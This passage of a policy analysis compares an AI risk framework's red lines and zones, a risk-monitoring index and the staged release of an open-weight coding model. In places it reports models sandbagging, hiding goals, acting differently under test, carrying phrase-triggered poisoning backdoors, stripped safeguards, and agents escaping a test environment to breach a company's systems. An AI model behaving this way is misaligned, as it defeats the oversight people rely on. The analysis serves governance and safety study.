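One possible reason is that a line for accidents would have to restrict what operators do more than what models can do. The hospital agent in the previous section deleted the wrong files because the hospital had given it administrator rights. A sensible line might forbid giving any AI system unsupervised control over a whole region's records. A developer can recommend such a rule but cannot enforce it in every hospital. Still, the E-T-C analysis lists human error among its threat sources and covers the deployment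 environment, so the framework already has what it needs to define a line for accidents.

Collusion is the only systemic risk that Chen and colleagues tested. They explain its lack of lines the same way they explain their missing verdict on fraud, which is that capability alone cannot settle how great the risk is. By the framework's own method, that is also true of cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the difference can only be one of degree. A single model's ability to write an exploit is a good indication of the danger, while fraud by a group of agents depends heavily on how they interact and on how banks and users respond. Chen and colleagues did give models safety scores for collusion, and they report lower scores in newer models. A worrying trend would therefore be visible, but developers would have no line marking when to act on it.

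Tse and colleagues list misuse and accidents as risks of open-weight release. They leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse, and they promise to add them if such evidence appears. This explains why the companion discusses neither at length, but not why Framework 2.0 has no line for systemic risks. Tse and colleagues still adopt the red line for loss of control.

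As a result, misuse is the only type of risk for which the companion has both a discussion and a red line. It discusses accidents but has no red line for them, has a red line for loss of control but does not discuss it, and has neither for systemic risks. The missing red line for accidents matters because the accident risks that Tse and colleagues describe are serious. For instance, a flaw in a popular open-weight model can spread to many products built on it, so that they all fail in the same way, and the original developer cannot force anyone to install a fix.

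### The features of the lines compared

The table lists the features of each area from Chen and colleagues' test definitions and scenarios. The severity of loss of control comes from AI45Lab.

| Area | Kind of limit | Number in the definition | Measured against | Severity of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Capability, linked to attack scenarios | None | Human teams in security competitions | Breach of well-defended systems or simultaneous strikes on strategic targets |
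| Biological threats | Capability, combined with how often the model refuses | None | Barriers facing an attacker of unspecified skill | A complex biological weapon, with no number of victims |
| Chemical threats | Capability, combined with how often the model refuses | None | Not specified | Not specified beyond the general criteria |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Effect on the opinions of people or models | None; the shift must be "significant" | The target's earlier opinion | Often against the target's interests, but harm is not required |
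| Loss of control | Capability for self-replication; behaviour for dishonesty, sandbagging and hidden goals | None | Human supervision | No clear path to regaining control |

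## From a line to a decision: the green, yellow and red zones

The framework uses three risk zones to connect where a model stands against the lines with what its developer should do next, and it defines each zone by that decision. A green model has manageable risk, so its developer can deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it. For a yellow model, the developer must strengthen its mitigations and control deployment. For a red model, the developer must suspend development "and/or" deployment until it has adequately mitigated the risks.

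A model can be in different zones for different risks. Most models in the 2025 tests were yellow for persuasion but green for cyber offence. A single overall colour would be of little use, because a model that is too persuasive needs different safeguards from one that has dangerous knowledge of pathogens. Chen and colleagues also rate most of their experiments on a finer scale of six dots, on which the cyber tests get two and persuasion gets three. Only the zone affects the decision, so a developer has no new duties when its model moves from one dot to two.

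### What each zone requires

The table combines Chen and colleagues' decisions with the labels from Tse and colleagues' open-weight companion. The companion attributes the yellow safeguards to Framework 2.0. The green safeguards and the re-evaluation of red models come from the companion's own rules for open weights.

| Zone and label | Decision | Safeguards and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable | Routine deployment | Baseline safety practices, model documentation, monitoring after release |
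| Yellow: tolerable | Controlled deployment, with authorisation | Identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, oversight of where and how customers deploy the model |
| Red: unacceptable | Suspension of development and/or deployment | Further risk reduction, then re-evaluation |

The three yellow safeguards address different parts of the E-T-C analysis. Identity checks address the threat source, since a criminal has to give a name before using the model and can't as easily escape a ban by opening a new account. Restrictions on inputs and outputs limit how much of the model's capability a user can reach. Oversight of deployment addresses the environment, so a provider could refuse to let a hospital run the model with administrator rights over its whole network. All three require a provider that controls users' access to the model, so they fail for open-weight models.

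Framework 2.0 also sets out duties for the developer as an organisation, which cover risk committees, review boards and internal lines of accountability. Company practice varies widely. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published safety policies. The median company gets 20% for risk governance, but one that copied the best performer on each criterion would get 75%. That gap is wider than for risk identification, analysis or treatment.

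Outside oversight depends on what a developer publishes. Tse and colleagues want the developer of a frontier model to document whether the model reasons at length before it answers, and whether the safety monitor checks all of that reasoning or only the final output. A monitor that checks only the output could miss a model that plans something harmful and then gives a harmless-looking answer. The developer should also state the residual risk that its monitoring does not address.

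### Evaluating, mitigating and evaluating again

A developer rarely goes from a yellow finding to a release in one step. Tse and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of risk reduction "until risks reach acceptable levels". The developer evaluates the model, applies safeguards, and evaluates again to estimate the residual risk. If too much remains, it adds safeguards or narrows the release, then repeats the evaluation.

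The second evaluation measures residual risk, so the evaluator has to leave the model's safeguards on and try to get past them. They should be off in the first evaluation, which measures what the model can do. A developer that only repeated this capability test would get the same score and learn nothing about its filters.

It is less clear whether safeguards change the model's colour. Under the companion's rules, a model is green if its residual risk is broadly acceptable, which suggests that good safeguards could turn a yellow model green. The developer might then treat it as a green model and drop the identity checks that had made it safe. It makes more sense to keep the model yellow for as long as its safety depends on those checks. Under either approach, a red model can move to yellow, since its suspension lasts only until the developer has adequately reduced the risk.

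AI45Lab recommends periodic re-evaluation after release. Tse and colleagues say developers should also test a model again after any material change in its training data, the later stages of its training, its architecture, the tools it can use or the way it is released. They wrote this list for open-weight developers, but it suits hosted models just as well, because a provider can give the model new tools at any time.

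### The British idea of tolerable risk

British safety regulators have used the labels "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable" for decades. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained its approach in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. It extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

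The regulator gives rough figures for the edges of the bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The courts defined that phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble required are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If the employer is prosecuted, it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

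The companion uses the same labels but includes no such test. Tse and colleagues consider yellow-zone risks tolerable only when developers and hosting platforms have put "a set of mitigation measures" in place. Chen and colleagues ask for "strengthened" mitigations in the yellow zone but don't say how strong. The full rules in Framework 2.0 may be more demanding, but under the wording quoted here, a developer can stop reducing a risk once it is low enough. A British operator must keep checking whether another affordable precaution would lower it further.

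Suppose a provider's safeguards leave 20 cases of serious misuse a year, which its risk committee considers tolerable. Another check, costing $50,000 a year, would prevent 15 of those cases. Under the companion's wording, the provider could release the model without the check. A British regulator would expect the provider to add it unless the $50,000 were grossly disproportionate to the harm from those 15 cases.

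This kind of test would suit the yellow zone. The companion already calls for developers to weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on an expert meeting about risk tiers, warns that the benefits of AI releases are still hard to estimate. The British test avoids part of this difficulty because it compares the cost of one precaution with the risk that precaution removes, so nobody has to put a value on the whole model.

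It would be harder to apply to AI than to a power station, though. British inspectors usually start from an industry's established good practice, and the frontier AI industry has had little time to establish any. A developer would also have to estimate how much misuse a new filter prevents, even though it may not have detected all the misuse that occurred.

### One model from a yellow finding to release

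This case and its numbers are invented. A company sells access to a hosted coding model and has trained a new version. Before testing, it set its yellow line for cyber offence at working exploits for 10 of 50 known vulnerabilities.

The evaluation team tests the model without safeguards, and it writes 20 working exploits. The team reports that anyone with a payment card can open an account, so a criminal gang could easily become a customer. But the model fails every time on simulated networks with active defenders. The team concludes that the model has crossed the yellow line but that release is unlikely to lead to a red-line outcome, such as the breach of a well-defended system.

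The product team adds a filter for dangerous requests and asks for permission to release. Testers posing as customers then try to obtain the 20 exploits and get 12 of them, mostly by splitting each request into harmless-looking parts. The company's risk committee refuses permission on that evidence.

The company then adds identity checks, replaces the filter with a monitor that reads whole sessions, and blocks internet access for new customers. This time the testers get two exploits, and an outside laboratory that repeats the attack gets the same two. An older model that anyone can download can already write both, so the marginal risk is small. The committee approves release to verified customers and publishes the test results and its estimate of the residual risk.

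The model remains yellow because it could still write 20 exploits without the safeguards. Six months later, the company wants to let the model scan live networks. That is a new tool, so the evaluation team has to test the model again before the committee can approve it.

The quality of the decision depended on the committee and its evidence. If the head of sales had chaired the committee, the first filter might have been enough.

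### Suspending development, deployment or both

The phrase "and/or" lets a developer with a model in the red zone stop building it, stop offering it, or do both. Read literally, it would let a company pause work on the next version while still selling the one that crossed the line. Tse and colleagues mention restrictions on both development and deployment when they introduce the red zone, but they prescribe only suspending release.

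Suspending release is probably enough for persuasion, since a model that the public cannot use has no large audience to manipulate. It is much less reassuring for loss of control, because a model that can copy itself to other machines may be able to do so during training or testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it. A thief could also steal an unreleased model and use it for an attack.

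Still, a complete ban on development would also forbid the further training that a developer usually needs to make a red model safer. The framework could instead set different rules for different areas of risk. For loss of control, a red finding would stop all training that adds capability but let safety training continue under tight security. The boundary between the two kinds of training is blurred, but a developer would find it harder to exploit than the wording "and/or".

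### Zones without probabilities

AI45Lab names "severity and likelihood scales" among the pillars of the framework, and Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate both. But neither gives a figure for how likely a catastrophe must be before a model enters the red zone. The British regulator, by contrast, regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes, asks companies for "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk but lets them propose their own.

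The lack of a number matters most when risks add up. If ten releases each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%. Ten committees could each find their own model's risk tolerable without anyone having agreed to the total. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that society accepts the risk from all companies together. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound, and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Developers can't add up green, yellow and red ratings, so even a rough range of probabilities would help with that review.

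Caution about exact figures is reasonable because there is no record of past catastrophes to calculate them from. A company that had to state a number might choose one just below the limit and defend it with assumptions that outsiders couldn't check. A range published with its assumptions would be more honest than a single figure and more useful than a colour alone.

### Who can lift a suspension

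Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a red model "pending re-evaluation", but they do not say who must re-evaluate the model or who can then end the suspension. If the developer's own risk committee does both, the company that loses money during the suspension also decides when it ends.

The developer has the best information about its model. Its staff know how they trained it, and if a faulty test caused the red finding, they can probably correct it within days. An outside body would need access to the model and time to understand it. This is a strong argument for letting developers handle yellow findings themselves, but a much weaker one for red findings, where a mistake could be irreversible. Red findings should also be rare, so requiring an independent evaluator to confirm the result would add little work.

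### Whether anyone is bound

The framework is voluntary, so neither Concordia AI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory can order another company to suspend a model. In the first round of tests, most of the eighteen models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. That zone calls for controlled deployment, but anyone could already download thirteen of the eighteen models, so at least some of the yellow ones were beyond such control.

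Signed promises have not worked much better. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by the second half of 2025. Western companies can also weaken their own policies, and some of the commitments examined in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* appear to have become less strict over time without clear justification. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants advanced AI to have strict risk thresholds, as other high-risk technologies do.

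Voluntary rules are easier to correct than laws, which is an advantage while the lines are this uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier safety frameworks have to account for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. If the yellow line for persuasion is too low, as the 2025 results may suggest, a law based on it would have restricted most of the models on the market for little benefit. That is a reason to keep the yellow lines out of law until evaluators have tested them further. A government could still make it compulsory to publish zone decisions with their evidence, since this would not fix where any line lies.

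## Monitoring released models with a risk index

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeats its tests as new models come out. Shanghai AI Laboratory's two rounds of tests, in July 2025 and February 2026, each covered a single point in time. AI45Lab recommends versioned assessments and tracking the most important risks over time, which is roughly what the platform does. Concordia AI runs benchmarks on released models but doesn't monitor how people use them. It condenses the results into a risk index for each area and labels its reports by quarter.

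The platform and the framework are separate projects. SGInnovate's *frontier ai safety 2026 evidence risks and road ahead*, the programme of an event in Singapore, lists the framework under Shanghai AI Laboratory and the platform under Concordia AI alone.

### Models, areas and benchmarks

Concordia AI launched the platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and summarised the report in a post, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. At launch, the platform covered models from fifteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

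The argument for such a service is that developers' own assessments lack a common standard and independent verification, while occasional outside tests don't show change over time. Self-assessments are also becoming more common. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve.

The platform tracks cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Framework 2.0 also has a red line for large-scale persuasion, which the platform did not cover at launch. This gap is significant because persuasion was the area where most models reached the yellow zone in the laboratory's 2025 tests.

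The table lists the benchmarks that the launch post names.

| Area | Tests of capability | Tests of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | WMDP-Cyber (knowledge), CyberSecEval2 (exploiting vulnerabilities), CyBench (capture the flag) | None specific to the area |
| Biological risks | BioLP-Bench (faulty protocols), two parts of LAB-Bench (cloning experiments; DNA and protein sequences) | SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio (refusal of harmful requests) |
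| Chemical risks | WMDP-Chem (knowledge relevant to weapons) | SOSBench-Chem (refusal of harmful requests) |
| Loss of control | None | MASK (honesty) |
| Not tied to one area | None | StrongReject (resistance to 31 ways of getting round safeguards) |

Loss of control has the least coverage. Concordia AI treats honesty as an early warning indicator for it, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But an honest model could still copy itself to another machine, and none of the named benchmarks tests for that.

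### How two scores become one index

In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score. The risk index combines them, so a very capable model can still have a low index if its safeguards are good. The launch post doesn't give the formula or a full set of scores for any model, so readers can't recompute an index from it.

The choice of formula matters, as an example with three invented models shows. Suppose one rule subtracts the safety score from 100, multiplies the result by the capability score, and divides by 100. A second rule subtracts half the safety score from the capability score.

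| Model | Capability | Safety | Index by multiplying | Index by subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 32 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 42 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 27.5 | 30 |

Model B is the riskiest under the first rule and model A under the second. Both rules are reasonable, and the scores alone don't determine which is right. Choosing between them means deciding how much extra safety makes up for a given gain in capability.

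Concordia AI also reports a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which does not require this choice. It is the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Models A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is more capable and less safe than C. Under any formula in which risk rises with capability and falls with safety, the riskiest model must be on this frontier.

Most of the models on the actual frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. This finding is more robust than a ranking of models by the index.

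### What the first report found

The highest index that any model had reached rose in all four areas over the year:

- 31% in cyber offence
- 38% in biological risks
- 17% in chemical risks
- 50% in loss of control

These figures are cumulative maximums, so they can't fall. If one developer releases a model riskier than any before it, the maximum rises and stays there, even if every other developer's models become safer. The maximum is a sensible measure of the worst model an attacker could choose, but it doesn't describe the typical model.

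The trends for each model family provide more detail. Concordia AI compares families rather than countries; the table adds the developers and where they are based.

| Family | Developer | Trend in the risk index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI, United States | Low in all four areas |
| Claude | Anthropic, United States | Low in all four areas |
| Grok | xAI, United States | Sharp rise in loss of control |
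| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | Early rise, then a fall, in cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | The same rise and fall |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, China | The same rise and fall |
| Hunyuan | Tencent, China | Steep rise in biological risks |

The two model families with the lowest risk are American, but so is Grok, which has a higher risk. Three of the four Chinese families were improving in the misuse areas by the end of the period. A developer's safety work seems to explain these differences better than its nationality does.

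The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, found a similar result for Anthropic on its own risk index. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score on that index when the model was released. Agreement between two separately compiled indices makes it less likely that Claude's low scores result from one organisation's choice of formula.

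The most capable models were mostly closed, but the remaining open and closed models had similar capability and safety. The exception was biology, where Concordia AI says that open-weight models "score notably lower" without specifying which score. Open-weight models could therefore be less dangerous than closed ones in biology, if the score is for capability, or more dangerous, if it is for safety.

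Many models had weak safeguards. Only 40% scored above 80 on StrongReject, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. On MASK, four models scored above 80, while 30% scored below 50. Four models also outperformed human experts at finding faults in biological protocols, the kind of practical help that the laboratory's own biology test measures.

### The two findings of 2026

Concordia AI published its report on the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the main finding was that safeguards against misuse had improved while loss-of-control safety had stagnated.

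The improvement is notable because the first report had found little progress in how often models refused harmful chemical requests. The two trends may have split because a developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests, train a model to refuse them and count the refusals, while examples of a model hiding its intentions are much harder to collect. Training against the known examples may also only teach the model to hide its intentions better.

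Identity checks and filters can make up for weak refusals, but they do little if the model itself misleads the people who supervise it.

Version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Frontier risk monitoring was one of the three themes of the safety forum held there that day, according to Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), a Chinese news report. In August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

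The headline doesn't specify the threshold, the models or the area of risk, and it doesn't connect the threshold to the framework's yellow or red lines. The threshold could be a level of the index that Concordia AI chose for the platform, or it could be the performance of human experts, which the first report used as a comparison in biology.

A high index alone could not show that a model had crossed a red or yellow line, because the index does not include the threat source or the deployment environment. The announcement is therefore evidence that several models passed a level Concordia AI considers important, but not that any crossed either line.

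### What a severalfold rise means

The risk index is built from test scores that nobody has calibrated against actual harm, so if the index triples, the chance of a catastrophe has not necessarily tripled.

An index can also change proportionally much more than the scores it combines. Under the invented multiplication rule, a model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 80 has an index of 10. If its successor scores 75 and 60, the index triples to 30, although capability rose by only half and safety fell by only a quarter.

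The benchmarks of the first report left little room for a severalfold rise in cyber capability. Top scores there had gone up as follows:

| Benchmark | Top score a year earlier | Top score in the first report | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% |
| CyBench | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% |
| Plain average of the three | 49.8 | 73.2 | 47% |

An average of 73.2 can rise by only 37% before it reaches 100. A severalfold rise in the cyber index would therefore require a large fall in some model's safety score, harder tests or a new scale. A general fall in safety is unlikely because misuse safeguards were improving, according to the first-quarter findings, but a single badly secured model could still set a new maximum.

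A harder test could easily produce a severalfold rise. Suppose an old model and a new one score 85 and 95 on an easy test, but 5 and 30 on a hard one. The new model's score is about 12% higher on the easy test and six times as high on the hard one. Both results are correct, so "severalfold" means little unless the reader knows how difficult the test was. Concordia AI could rule out a mere change of scale by also scoring older models on the new version.

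Some of the rise is probably real. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models independently, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they could complete hour-long software tasks, one measure of autonomy, more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. In cybersecurity, models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025.

### How much depends on the choice of benchmarks

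The average cyber score also depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. The average top score rises by 47% with all the benchmarks, 36% without CyberSecEval2, and 64% without WMDP-Cyber. An analyst could nearly double the reported growth by leaving out one reasonable benchmark instead of another. The top scores may come from different models, but the same problem applies to the scores of a single model.

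Safety scores vary just as much between benchmarks. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio both measure how often a model refuses harmful biological requests. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests. Only 15% did so on SOSBench-Bio, where 35% of models refused fewer than 20%. A platform using only SciKnowEval would make biological safeguards look much better than one using only SOSBench-Bio.

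Publishing each test result next to the index helps with this problem by showing readers which test changed the index. The American AI security company Gray Swan keeps a similar public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports each model's results test by test. Gray Swan also writes its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data. WMDP and CyBench are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers, which would inflate its capability score.

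Concordia AI has no frontier model of its own to promote, but it wrote the open-weight companion with Z.AI, a developer whose models any survey of the market should include. Even outsiders who don't suspect bias have reason to want the formula and the raw scores, so that they can check the results.

### What the index misses after release

A benchmark score describes a model under the conditions of the test, so the index stays the same when a company gives the model new tools or someone trains an open-weight copy to stop refusing requests. The platform's operators would have to test the altered copy, and they may not know it exists.

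Tools for tracking models after release could fill part of this gap. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that watermarks and methods of identifying models can help researchers trace models' outputs and study how models spread, but that developers use these tools inconsistently. It also warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Such attacks may need few resources even against large models. A poisoned model could pass every standard test if it misbehaves only when its input contains a phrase the attacker chose.

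Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the report's critical findings. The effect would be worst for the loss-of-control index, because a model that is honest only when it detects an evaluation would still score well for honesty.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. In November 2026, Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get chemical weapons help from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that monitors its accounts might notice the attacker after the third attempt, but the index doesn't record whether a provider does this.

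Finally, quarterly reports are slow compared with the pace of model releases. The report for the first quarter of 2026 came out almost two months after the quarter ended, so a model released in early January could have been in use for nearly five months by then.

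## Open-weight release and the practice of Chinese developers

The safeguards that Framework 2.0 prescribes for the yellow zone assume a hosted model, whose provider can close a criminal's account or take the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

This is a serious gap for a Chinese framework because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI all publish the weights of leading models. Tech Policy Press concludes that officials in Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In the November 2026 companion, Tse and colleagues adapt the framework to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models. Weaker open models, including most academic and hobby projects, fall outside the companion's scope.

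### Why the thresholds sit lower

Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models partly because people can run them anywhere, without supervision. A release also reaches all four of the companion's types of actor at once, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources, so the developer can't give the model to a hospital's security team while withholding it from a gang that wants to attack the hospital.

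The developer decides how much lower the threshold should be. In the invented case of the coding model, the company set its yellow line at 10 working exploits out of 50. For an open-weight version, it might choose either 8 or 2 and still follow the advice. Tse and colleagues add that thresholds could rise again if the community around open models becomes good at finding threats, but they give no test for when that has happened.

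Hardware costs limit the danger somewhat. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest open models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. That is probably right for retraining such a model but less so for using it. The page hosting Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 37 compressed versions, which need less memory. Someone could also run an altered copy on rented servers and sell access to it.

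### What an attacker could draw out of the weights

Tse and colleagues want the assessment of an open-weight model to cover the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it through further training, whereas a developer can assess a closed model with its safeguards on. Safety training is the only safeguard that reliably comes with the weights, and attackers can often undo it with little effort. A company can also weaken it by accident when adapting the model to its own data.

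The developer therefore has to try to remove its own model's safeguards before release, then repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities on the altered copy. As an example, Tse and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who in 2025 adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with other open and closed models.

Ordinary testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. If a model answers 2 of 100 dangerous requests before tampering and 95 after, the second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to release its weights. The gap tends to widen as models get larger, so Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate it before they decide how large a model to train. They also want outside auditors to have full access to the weights.

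The result depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into the attack. The best-resourced actors in the companion can match the developer's resources, so a realistic simulation might have to cost about as much as the training that made the model safe. A developer that spends a few thousand dollars on attacking its model will learn little beyond what a small team could do with it.

Removing hazardous material from the training data is one of the more durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which this did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing facts from documents or a search tool. The method is likely to work better in biology than in cyber offence, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it.

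### Comparing a release with what already exists

The companion bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring for an open model that exceeds them. A model on a par with them would need standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance, and one well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the community.

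Open-weight models have been getting closer to closed ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in mid-2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The drawback of comparing a model with the frontier is that the frontier moves. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 on a test of cyber offence this year and 90 next year. An open model that scores 55 would need a third-party audit this year but only a light check next year, even though a criminal could do the same things with it. The lighter check is reasonable if defences have improved in the meantime, but the companion's scale doesn't require this improvement.

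Comparing an open-weight model with closed models also understates its marginal risk, because closed-model providers can refuse requests and ban users, who could then turn to an open model of equal capability. The better baseline is the most capable open-weight model already in circulation. That comparison can still miss risk that builds up over many small releases, so developers would also need the companion's periodic review of the cumulative trend.

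### The three zones for open weights

Tse and colleagues keep the three colours but change what they mean for release.

| Zone | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights | Residual risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for altered versions, including ones without safeguards |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release | Developer and hosting platforms both apply mitigations; options include access for vetted researchers, access for specific uses, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates release |
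| Red | Suspended or postponed release | Re-evaluation; if a model turns red after release, the response shifts to platforms and other parts of the ecosystem |

A model qualifies for the green zone only if its altered versions are also acceptable. A model that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests belongs in the yellow zone at best.

Most of the options for a yellow-zone model keep the weights from the public, so in practice the model stays closed or partly closed. Staged release is harder to judge because it may end with the weights public. If the model is still in the yellow zone then, all the restrictions end and the danger is the same as it would have been without the delay.

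A delay can still be useful. Testers may find that the model is less dangerous than its developer feared, or software companies may use the time to fix the flaws the model can find. A rival may also publish an equally capable model, which reduces the marginal risk. Tse and colleagues don't specify which of these would justify the final stage. A developer could avoid the problem by announcing in advance what result would make it keep the weights private.

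After release, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope are the main places where anyone can still check users or take down dangerous variants. Their control is limited because restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

### Leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss-of-control and systemic risks out of the companion's list for lack of substantial evidence that openness makes them worse. The companion's own premises provide a good argument for including them. The provider of a hosted model usually has a clear path to regaining control because it can switch off the servers, but nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. Self-replication would also be easier, because an AI agent could download its own weights instead of stealing them. And strangers who retrain a model can give it tendencies that its developer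 never tested for, which Tse and colleagues themselves count among the threat sources.

Waiting for evidence is also risky when a release is irreversible. If openness makes loss of control worse, the proof may come from a model that is already on thousands of machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, instead recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. It describes the risks of open weights as systemic.

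The omission of systemic risks is partly a difference in terminology, because Tse and colleagues classify the shared flaws of popular base models as accident risks.

In defence of the companion, keeping the weights private did not prevent the clearest recent case of AI agents escaping their developer's control. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating in mid-2026 escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated the breach with an open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, because the guardrails on American frontier models had stopped them from helping. If control is most likely to fail during training and testing, a rule about release comes too late to help. Open weights also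 let outside researchers look for hidden goals inside a model, which they generally can't do through a hosted service.

This defence shows that closed models can escape control and that open ones can be useful afterwards. It doesn't rule out that openness adds risk, because nobody knows how the same incident would have gone with a model that anyone could copy and restart. The objection seems stronger insofar as meeting it would take little extra work. A developer already has to test for loss of control to know whether its model has crossed the red line, so the companion could require it to repeat those tests on altered versions. Tse and colleagues could add that requirement without claiming more evidence than they have.

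### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI tried a staged release three months before the companion came out. On 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios, the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

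The wider public could use the model sooner than that. Z.AI opened its paid programming interface on 19 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, and released the weights on the evening of 28 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI reserved sensitive exploit features for the vetted partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests. Neither measure could restrict people who had downloaded the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how they modified or used the model.

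GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Z.AI writes in the *GLM-5.3* card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, but its ability to exploit them grew even more. The table shows Z.AI's published scores.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open weights) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
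|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 76.5 |

On the companion's later scale, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the leading closed models at finding flaws, which calls for a third-party audit, but much worse at exploiting them. A developer could choose the test that leads to the lighter duty. GLM-5.3's marginal risk in exploitation looks considerable when the comparison is with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

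It is less clear what the partners tested. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) names Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory among more than ten teams that had worked with Z.AI since GLM-5.2. The teams found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. This work is valuable because it gives defenders a start, but using the models to find weaknesses in other people's software is different from testing what a criminal could do with GLM-5.3 after removing its safeguards.

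Z.AI carried out a safety evaluation during the two weeks, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card reports capability scores but not its results, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation included tampering or what would have made Z.AI cancel the release.
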